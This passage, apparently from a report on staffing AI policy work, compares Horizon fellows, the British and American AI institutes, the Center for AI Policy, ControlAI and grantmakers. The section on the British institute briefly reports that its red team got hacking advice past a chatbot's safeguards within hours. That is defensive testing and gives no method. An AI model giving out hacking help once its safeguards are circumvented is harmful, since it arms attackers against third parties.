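Critics of Horizon have talked mostly about money and very little about the fellows' age. The closest thing to a complaint about youth in Politico's article came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who said that views people pick up as students stay with them for a long time, but he was talking about effective altruism at universities. His comparison of Open Philanthropy's AI network with one that Eric Schmidt had built was about money. The article treated Matheny and Alstott of RAND similarly, and both had worked in the White House. The later dispute over CSET's borrowed staff also mostly concerned senior people.

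The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has also sent researchers to work in Congress since 1973, most of them with doctorates. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows whom the society had placed in Senate offices. Although the society was long established and its fellows were well qualified, critics again objected that organisations with a stake in AI law were paying for the people who advised lawmakers.

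The AAAS fellows had a more obvious conflict of interest than Horizon's in one respect, because AI companies were among their direct funders. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. The comparison shows that funding is enough to cause a backlash even when the fellows are highly qualified, but it doesn't rule out that inexperience makes the backlash worse. An aide who has never worked on policy may depend more on ideas from the programme that trained them, and a senator's staff may find it harder to dismiss a critic's suspicions about someone they have just met.

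Experience doesn't seem to protect people either. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports an accusation that the effective altruism movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". A group that replaced its young fellows with well-connected veterans could expect the same charge if its donors stayed the same. The Trump administration has also been willing to recruit young people itself. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into government. Experienced staff from private companies can take leave to train and mentor them, according to Euronews (2025).

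By September 2026, administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". This is a problem for Horizon, which lists that department among its alumni's employers and recruited for executive branch posts that summer. An agency head wanting to avoid a political fight may turn down a fellow because of a grant made in 2022, even if the fellow has published essays against the donor's views.

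## The British and American AI institutes: recruiting experts into government at speed

Horizon's fellows join existing offices. In 2023 the British government instead set out to build a whole team of AI experts inside a ministry, and the United States started a similar institute a few months later. Both institutes had to compete with AI companies for recruits, and both have since been through a change of government.

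The British team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It mainly tests powerful AI models, often before companies release them, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, had much the same purpose. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

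### From one researcher to about 200 staff

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who worked on the most advanced AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience and had paused a PhD to join in April.

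Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported more than 50 years, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Seven weeks later, its second progress report (2023) put the total at 150. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave the first headcount, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) updated it, and the institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, gives the latest figures.

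| Date | Staff | Combined research experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 years |
| September 2023 | – | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years |
| Early 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 technical researchers | – |
| June 2026 | about 200, including over 100 technical staff | – |

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, reports roughly 100 employees, a figure that probably covers only the technical staff.

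If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they had about seven years each on average, which is a lot in a field as young as frontier AI but well short of the twenty-year career of the former official in the example. The measure also favours experience by design, since one professor with 20 years in the field adds as much as 20 people with a year each, and a new graduate adds nothing. It also doesn't show how much time people gave. Yarin Gal, the first research director, for example, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford.

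The taskforce borrowed some of its early expertise from other organisations. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined temporarily on secondment. Outside groups, including RAND and ARC Evals (now METR), helped design the tests. The taskforce had 11 such partners by October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024.

Borrowed experts can also leave quickly. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan the research, returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whose appointment the taskforce had announced in October, had left her role as a research director by February, partly to focus on other projects.

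Still, the team was useful early. By February 2024, about eight months after Hogarth arrived, it had started testing models before their release. Eight months is less than a quarter of a three-year window. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models.

### Hiring rules and pay

In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service, that leading AI researchers were used to starting work about a week after they applied. Civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, which takes much longer.

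The law lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a new way of using this power, called "Class Approvals". The Commission limited the type of role and the method of selection, and the institute could then hire a small number of people within those limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute had to report regularly on its use of the scheme, and the Commission publishes the exempt appointments it approves above a certain rank.

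After the pilot, the Commission raised the number of exemptions and offered the scheme to other organisations. The Commission is a regulator describing its own success, and it doesn't say how many people were hired or how much time was saved. The scheme also came after the 2023 hiring rush, so it can't explain how the first 23 researchers were recruited.

The taskforce still had to follow the Treasury's normal spending controls, and the usual rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs they could take after leaving still applied to its staff. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining.

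Nationality is less of an obstacle in Britain than in the United States, where only citizens can get security clearances. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, though its non-technical staff have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Not every role requires security vetting.

The Frontier AI Taskforce admitted in October 2023 that it could not compete with AI companies on pay and would have to attract people with its mission. The AI Security Institute has advertised a technical role outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data jobs, which gives it some flexibility on pay. But according to The Star, staff below the senior leadership can earn no more than £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some called their time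 in government a "tour of duty".

Respected recruits seem to have attracted others. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring in July 2023, a candidate doubted that they would ever recruit someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024. The worked example leaves out the value that a senior hire adds by attracting other people.

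### Officials and researchers in charge together

Hogarth joked in his first report that he was still learning "how to speak 'civil service'". He brought in Oliver Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, to run the organisation. Ilott had also worked on Brexit legislation and run a COVID strategy team at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British government. He was known for building teams, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had to agree to release him.

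Ilott was senior in rank but had worked in the civil service only since 2017, after working as a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Jade Leung led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI before joining the institute in October 2023. She became chief technology officer in 2024 and ran the institute alongside Ilott, though neither had much experience in the other's field.

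The taskforce also recruited an advisory board of people too senior to hire. It included the deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, and Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI. A board like this gives a new team some standing with the intelligence agencies, but its members have other jobs and can't give the team much time.

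By 2026 the institute had made the pairing part of its formal structure. According to its advert for a new director, the director and the chief research officer are equal co-leaders. The director runs policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer runs the science. The institute asked for either a strong understanding of AI or a proven ability to acquire technical expertise quickly at the most senior levels. It can hire an official who will learn about AI on the job because its other leader is a scientist.

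The pairing is like putting a veteran with a technically trained colleague who might correct the veteran's misleading analogies. But here the technical person has equal authority and can stop a bad plan, which a junior colleague might find hard to do.

Younger staff have also had real responsibility. Rajkumar advised the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Hogarth credited him with influencing much of Britain's early spending on AI safety. Xander Davies, who was 25 in May 2026 and had studied at Harvard, led the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

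Nate Burnikell entered government through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds and then a graduate scheme. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he worked on the COVID response and on a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees before he became the taskforce's head of safety in 2023. He later led the institute's research and evaluation teams.

None of these three was like the recent graduates in the example. Rajkumar and Davies already had technical skills, and Burnikell had worked in government for about seven years by 2023. The institute does expect to teach some skills, since one of its technical job adverts lists the ability to learn through coaching as a selection criterion. But its record mostly supports hiring people in their twenties and thirties who already have either technical or government knowledge and can work beside people who have the other.

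### The American institute's first leaders

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist, became chief technology officer.

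Raimondo added to the institute's leadership in April. Christiano became head of AI safety, and the other appointees included a former manager of defence research programmes, a Stanford political philosopher and two officials from elsewhere in government. Like its British counterpart, the institute therefore combined technical experts with people who knew how government worked.

Christiano was an obvious candidate on technical grounds. At OpenAI he had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback that made modern chatbots possible, and he had founded the organisation that METR grew out of. But he had said publicly that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died.

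In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo appointed him anyway. The article relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to judge how many staff shared this fear.

The objection to Christiano was about his beliefs and associations, not a lack of experience. A funder worried about catastrophe would see the same beliefs as commitment to the mission. NIST's influence depends on companies and other agencies trusting it to measure neutrally, so its scientists had reason to worry about a leader outsiders might see as partisan. Christiano had by then been on the British advisory board for months, but an adviser can't set an agency's priorities.

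The US institute started work quickly. In August 2024, six months after Kelly's appointment, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release. It also ran several joint tests with the British institute that year.

### The change of administration in 2025

Kelly, a Biden appointee, resigned soon after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. She had been director for about a year. Ilott took over her other post, as chair of an international network of AI safety institutes, that July.

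Her staff had a different problem, because most new federal employees spend a year or two on probation, when an agency can dismiss them more easily. In February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The AI institute was barely a year old, so most of the people it had recruited from outside government were presumably on probation, however long they had worked at universities or companies.

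The institute survived with a narrower purpose. Vice-President JD Vance left its technical staff out of the delegation he took to an AI summit in Paris that February. When Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June, he told it to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI. It remained the companies' main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. A month later, the AI Action Plan that Dean Ball drafted gave it more work, including evaluating models for national security risks.

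The British and American governments also agreed in September 2025 to exchange staff between their AI institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The American government had dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name but was evidently still interested in testing.

By 2026 the British institute had far more funding than its American counterpart. The Star reported that CAISI would receive about $10 million that year, while the British government had backed its institute with £360 million, or about $480 million. The British figure covers more than one year, but even spread over ten years it would be nearly five times CAISI's annual budget.

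American agencies' role in testing was nevertheless growing. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that partly resembled the British approach. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

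### Pay, political backing and the mix of staff

Differences in pay don't explain much of what happened to the two institutes after they recruited their experts. The British limit of about $195,000 for most staff is almost the same as the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, and both are far below what AI companies offer. Each institute still recruited well-known researchers within months, though some flexibility on pay was probably necessary to get them.

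Both institutes paired scientists with experienced officials, so the mix of staff isn't a good explanation either. The British one had many more people, with over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and over 100 two years later, but that was mostly because it had more money.

Political backing seems to best explain why the two institutes fared differently. The British taskforce was the prime minister's own project. Hogarth reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary, and Sunak released one of his senior aides to run it. When Labour won the 2024 election, the new government kept the institute and announced plans to establish it in law. In the United States, the president who had created the institute was succeeded by one who had promised to cancel his AI policy.

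The British institute has never faced a hostile government, which weakens this comparison. Its survival under Labour doesn't show that its staffing made it resilient. The Trump administration might have cut the British team too if it had inherited it.

Strong backing from the British government doesn't guarantee the institute access to companies' models. In November 2026, two years after the government's promise, the institute still had no legal power to make companies share them. It relies on goodwill, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Five months later, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt its access to new models, and its senior officials could not have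 prevented that through their contacts in London.

The mix of researchers and officials may affect how quickly an institute can use political support while it lasts. Without an official like Ilott, the British researchers might have spent 2023 learning how to get contracts and offices approved. The taskforce also needed researchers to have anything to show world leaders at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, where it demonstrated the risks it had been studying. Two institutes are too few to test this properly, but both started useful work within a year of getting their leaders.

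### Who kept their influence

The people who did best after a change of government had careers in the permanent civil service or had become useful to the new leaders. Ilott had worked in the office of a Conservative prime minister. Under Labour, he became interim director general for AI in August 2025, and a year later he was chosen for the larger job of running the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

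Leung became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser in 2025 and kept the post under his successor, Andy Burnham. She gave up her full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as an adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's head of AI, took over from Ilott as interim director in 2025. He had worked in government since 2007 and went back to GCHQ in 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he was replaced by Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute under Sunak. So the institute had three directors in about three years, but each new one already knew the work or the people. The government also abolished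 the department that housed the institute but kept the institute open.

In the American system, a new president replaces several thousand officials, so a senior person's influence depends much more on who wins the election. Kelly's year in charge is an example. In the worked example, a senior hire does 2.1 units of useful work in a year, and a trainee who starts on the same day takes about three years to do as much. The trainee is therefore the better choice only if they stay more than two years longer than the senior person. A trainee dismissed in the first year, as NIST's probationary staff might have been, produces no useful work.

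Once probation is over, junior staff are more likely than their bosses to keep their jobs, but they don't necessarily keep more influence, because a new administration can give them different work, as Lutnick did at CAISI. They can preserve knowledge of how to run the tests and whom to call at the companies. That knowledge becomes valuable again if the government changes its mind, as the Trump administration appeared to be doing by 2026.

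Burnikell is the best example of someone who stayed and rose. He became the institute's chief strategy officer in August 2026, three years after joining the taskforce. At the end of November, he and de Zoete wrote to the prime minister as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Someone with his background in 2023, who already had about seven years of government experience, could therefore reach the top of the institute within three years, though only just.

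Many technical staff will not stay that long. Exempt appointments last for a fixed period, and people on a "tour of duty" intend to leave. Some take their experience to other organisations in the field. Brigit Goebelbecker spent two years on strategy at the institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, and then became the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, according to its announcement, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

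Senior people can also take their influence to AI companies. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving government. Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the British taskforce's advisory board and later advised the prime minister on AI, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had kept his contacts through two changes of prime minister, and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, would now be able to use them.

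## Two campaigns that went straight to lawmakers: the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI

Unlike Clifford, the Center for AI Policy in Washington and ControlAI in London began with few or no political contacts. Both did advocacy, meaning they asked politicians for particular laws rather than researching policy or supplying staff to government. The Center lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. ControlAI began briefing members of the British Parliament in late 2024, and by September 2026 an MP had introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted.

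### An outsider's meetings in Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash and hath on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an earlier attempt. Akash had written for a political magazine at university but had done little policy work before joining the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, in 2023. That spring, Akash asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance about going to Washington to talk to congressional staff. Most thought the work was important but confusing, and hardly any had done it. Several were encouraging, but one fairly prominent person told Akash not to go.

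In May and June 2023 Akash had 50 to 70 meetings, mainly with legislative assistants and correspondents, who are among the more junior people in a congressional office. Most of the meetings came from a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. A few were with legislative directors, and staff introduced Akash to two members of Congress. The staff had dozens of other priorities and were glad to ask someone basic questions about AI.

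About one office in ten was considering AI legislation. Akash counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. Akash thought finding them was most of what the trip achieved. A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 was more sceptical, writing that the easiest offices to meet are often the least powerful and that their staff are practised at making visitors feel heard. The commenter thought Akash should have paid more attention to the committees, where members and lobbyists settle the wording of bills.

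Many staffers asked to see a draft bill, but Akash didn't have one. Akash later helped write one for the Center for AI Policy, which a friend, Thomas Larsen, was starting. Akash also introduced Larsen to the most sympathetic staffers.

### Who worked at the Center for AI Policy

The Center opened in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Jason Green-Lowe, who joined as legislative director and became executive director, described the later team in a fundraising post in May 2025.

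Green-Lowe said each of his three government relations staff had at least a decade on Capitol Hill, but his summaries of their careers mention work for Congress for only two of them. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman and had worked for the House transportation committee. Kate Forscey had advised a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley on technology. Mark Reddish had managed government affairs for a trade association of emergency-call services. Green-Lowe himself was a lawyer who had sued companies over unsafe products and helped homeless shelters follow federal rules. The policy staff included a former management consultant and a computer scientist.

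The Center had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They tried to meet most of the staff responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter. Their colleagues commented on other people's bills, ran events, organised student volunteers and wrote a model bill. The model bill would have required companies to pay for independent audits of their most advanced AI, and allowed a small government office to block a release if the audit was inadequate.

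All this cost about $1.6 million a year. More than 90% of it went on salaries and health insurance, roughly $150,000 for each of ten people. Green-Lowe said this was well below the market rate for such an experienced team. When he offered less in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

### What the Center achieved

By May 2025 the Center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three offices had accepted its edits to draft legislation. According to Green-Lowe, the edits would have made changes such as strengthening a safety office or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, which he attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. He wouldn't name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington convention, so outsiders can't judge how much the changes mattered.

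Endorsing a bill is easier than getting its text changed, since few sponsors turn down support. Still, three offices quoted the Center in their press releases. It was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million proposal to help companies that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are.

Legislative directors and committee lawyers met the Center repeatedly and asked for its advice, which is better evidence of trust. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the Center sent fifteen. Akash had mostly met more junior staff. The difference may be due to the former congressional aides, to two years of return visits, or to both. Green-Lowe didn't say who held which meetings, so we can't tell from the total of 406 what the aides added.

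### Why the Center closed

In 2024 several donors gave the Center six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting an employee and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several others turned it down, and none gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of its work. In May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month, and it closed soon afterwards.

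A former employee later gave a less flattering explanation, writing that the Center had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped only partly. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The employee had at first mostly blamed the funders, but gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world.

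The rival explanation is that funders favour research and set too high a bar for advocacy. They have reason to be stricter with advocacy, because bad research usually just wastes money, while clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law. The former employee accepted this but still thought funders were too strict, and estimated that advocacy got less than 3% of AI safety funding. Research results are also easier to count, and funders employ more former researchers than former campaigners. The Center's legal status allowed unlimited lobbying, but it also made fundraising harder, because donors couldn't deduct their gifts from tax and many foundations couldn't give at all.

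Funders' standing preference for research can't fully explain why the Center raised money easily in 2024 but could hardly raise any in 2025. Green-Lowe wrote that the Center's reputation among funders had fallen. Some funders told him that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safer, and a reader suggested that critical press coverage of donors' influence in Washington had made funders nervous. The Center's mistakes and the funders' caution probably both mattered, since cautious funders are most likely to turn down a group that has recently given them a reason for doubt.

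The Center had tried something close to mixed staffing. Green-Lowe recruited people who understood AI risk and people who understood Congress, and had each group teach the other. He admitted this took time. The team reached its full size of ten only in January 2025, 19 months after the launch, and had about five months at that size before the money ran out. At that pace, assembling the team would have taken more than half of a three-year window.

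### Green-Lowe's argument for advocacy

Green-Lowe used the crisis to argue that the whole field had its priorities backwards. AI companies get most of the profit from releasing a product early but bear only part of any harm it does. He thought people already understood this problem well enough and fixing it would take political pressure more than further study. Yet he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

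In a later post he answered the objection that the field should wait until it had more senior politicians to lead the effort. He argued that people get better at advocacy by doing it, and that about four hours of training is enough to stop most newcomers making remarks that sound partisan. Groups that wanted veterans could find them through a headhunter, for a fee of about 20% of the new employee's salary. They would also need multi-year funding, because experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages and are wary of an employer that may not last. By May 2025 the Center's own staff were looking for other jobs, with his encouragement.

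He also estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working regulations by October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, the date would move to 2030, well outside a three-year window.

Advocates also need specific proposals to put to lawmakers. Commenters on Akash and hath's dialogue disagreed about whether AI governance had produced many usable ones before 2023. One commenter knew of someone who had been gaining influence inside government but left to do research because the field had so few proposals to push for. A former official with excellent contacts could have the same problem. By 2025 the shortage was less serious, since the Center and others had written detailed bills.

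### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Leticia García Martínez, an economist with a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, leads its work with British lawmakers. She had already worked in policy consultancy, communications and research, but ControlAI had no contacts inside Parliament. A colleague usually came with her to meetings. Some of the colleagues who speak to lawmakers have scientific backgrounds and technical research experience.

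García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says she began by looking for lawmakers with an interest in AI, which was slow, and then found that writing to people without an introduction worked better than she had expected. She offered a 45-minute briefing, asked everyone she met to suggest a colleague, and kept writing to those who didn't reply, some of whom thanked her for persisting. Most of the lawmakers had done no more with AI than use a chatbot for simple tasks, and their few staff had no time to research it for them.

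At the end she asked for public support for a short statement. The statement said that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also described superintelligence as a threat to national security and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Parliamentary staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, and about one in three had signed.

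The pace then picked up. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and the statement had over 100 supporters. The first ten had been the hardest to win, because each would have been signing almost alone. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and some people ControlAI had never contacted became involved. By May the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

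So ControlAI built useful contacts in little more than a year, with about three people working on Parliament. Some of the contacts were very senior. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, among its supporters, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign. The studies of lobbyists suggest such contacts are valuable, but ControlAI persuaded these people to lend their names without having to hire them.

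lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest at winning lawmakers' support. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won about 45 supporters a year, less than half ControlAI's rate. But the writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The ranking also depends on whom they count. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16 months, though the referendum was a much more familiar cause with a sympathetic press.

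### Whether lawmakers believed them

A meeting is weak evidence that the lawmaker was convinced. Akash and García Martínez both warned that people in politics are polite to visitors and rarely tell them when a meeting was a waste of time. Both looked for responses that took some effort, such as an introduction to a colleague or, in Akash's case, a request for comments on a draft.

García Martínez thought she lacked the authority to convince anyone of an extinction risk by herself, so she began by handing the lawmaker the May 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting them read the list of signatories. Akash used the same statement once it was published. A newcomer can borrow credibility this way for a claim that famous scientists have already made. It works less well for the details of a bill, on which those scientists may disagree or have no opinion.

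A signature on ControlAI's statement is better evidence of belief than a friendly meeting, because constituents and journalists can ask a politician to defend it. Some supporters have gone further. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). His thanks also show that a busy peer may rely heavily on an outside group, whoever works there.

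### Whether they changed the law

Neither the Center nor ControlAI had changed a law by September 2026, but ControlAI had got proposals in front of Parliament. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

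Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it as a backbencher, and backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time.

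ControlAI's weak point was its access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The support of 100 lawmakers hadn't brought ControlAI regular contact with the ministers who could adopt its bill. The comparison isn't a fair test of ControlAI's skill, because the industry total covers dozens of companies and every department, and ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers.

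Encode, a youth-led American group, did help to pass an AI safety law. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high-school student. It was one of three official sponsors of California's SB 53, meaning outside groups that help to develop a bill and campaign for it. The law makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that Encode had also sponsored. Nobody can say how much of the result was due to Encode, which had plenty of experienced help. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, had been in the legislature since 2016, Encode's staff included a lawyer, and a group of experts appointed by Newsom had recommended some of the same measures.

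Newcomers got meetings in both Washington and London, and in London they also won public support. The clearest changes to legislation, the Center's three edits and SB 53, came from groups that by then combined newcomers with experienced people. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and the Center's edits never took effect.

### Differences between Parliament and Congress

Some of ControlAI's success may be due to the British system. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so a lawmaker who wants to learn about AI may have to attend the briefing in person. García Martínez met the lawmaker, not just an aide, in 126 of her 140 introductory briefings. Members of Congress have far more staff, who meet most visitors for them.

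ControlAI has met the same obstacle in Washington, where a group without contacts can get meetings, but usually with aides rather than members of Congress. According to lgonza, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee briefed staff in over 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but only 18 members. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about the same time.

Signing is also easier and less risky for a British lawmaker than voting or introducing a bill. About half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sit in the House of Lords, whose members don't face voters. The Center mostly asked American offices to alter or sponsor legislation, which takes more work and makes more enemies. Green-Lowe found that mentioning a ban on superintelligence research brought blank stares and a quick end to the meeting, so he asked for audits. The timing of the two campaigns also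 makes it hard to tell whether British politicians are more open to a ban. The Center closed more than a year before the British letter, and AI advanced a great deal in between. García Martínez thinks that visible harms such as deepfakes made lawmakers more willing to listen.

The two systems also turn support into law differently. A British government with a majority can pass or ignore almost any bill. In Congress, a committee chair can stop a bill, and a member with no role in government can sometimes get a paragraph into the annual defence bill. In Washington, someone who knows the committees is therefore useful as soon as a group has a text to propose, and this was the role of the Center's former aides. ControlAI already has more supporters than it can easily turn into votes, so it would probably gain more from one person ministers trust than from another person to brief backbenchers.

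## Coefficient Giving's grantmakers: choosing between commitment and experience

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was one of the funders that turned down the Center for AI Policy in 2025. In its own hiring, it has had to choose between people who know politics and people who share its aims. Its grantmakers look for projects, investigate them and recommend how much to give. Many AI policy groups depend on this money, so the grantmakers' backgrounds can affect what work the field does.

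Employers across AI safety describe the same choice, between committed juniors and experienced people with other priorities.

In the worked example, 70% of the senior hire's output serves the mission. For the senior hire to be better value than a trainee, that share would have to be at least about 58% over three years, or 85% over five. A group that expects to have little time can therefore accept a senior hire with more divided priorities. This assumes that the rest of the hire's work is harmless. If every two units of off-mission work cancelled one unit of useful work, the senior hire's value over three years would fall from 0.84 to 0.66 per unit of money, slightly below the trainee's 0.69.

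### Hiring straight from university

Julian Hazell joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team after graduate school and stayed for two and a half years. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he wrote that he took the job partly because it was the only AI safety job open to him and he was running out of savings. He guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants.

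Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the team, appealed for more applicants that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), posted under the name lukeprog. He expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from Good Ventures alone. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Yet the AI teams often hired fewer people than planned, and he said the money each unhired grantmaker would have moved usually sat in an account for another year.

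Salaries hardly matter here, because paying a veteran $150,000 more than a graduate would cost half a percent of the $30 million. The two hires should therefore be compared per post, and in the worked example the senior hire stays ahead for about 22 years. But several members of Muehlhauser's team had come straight from university.

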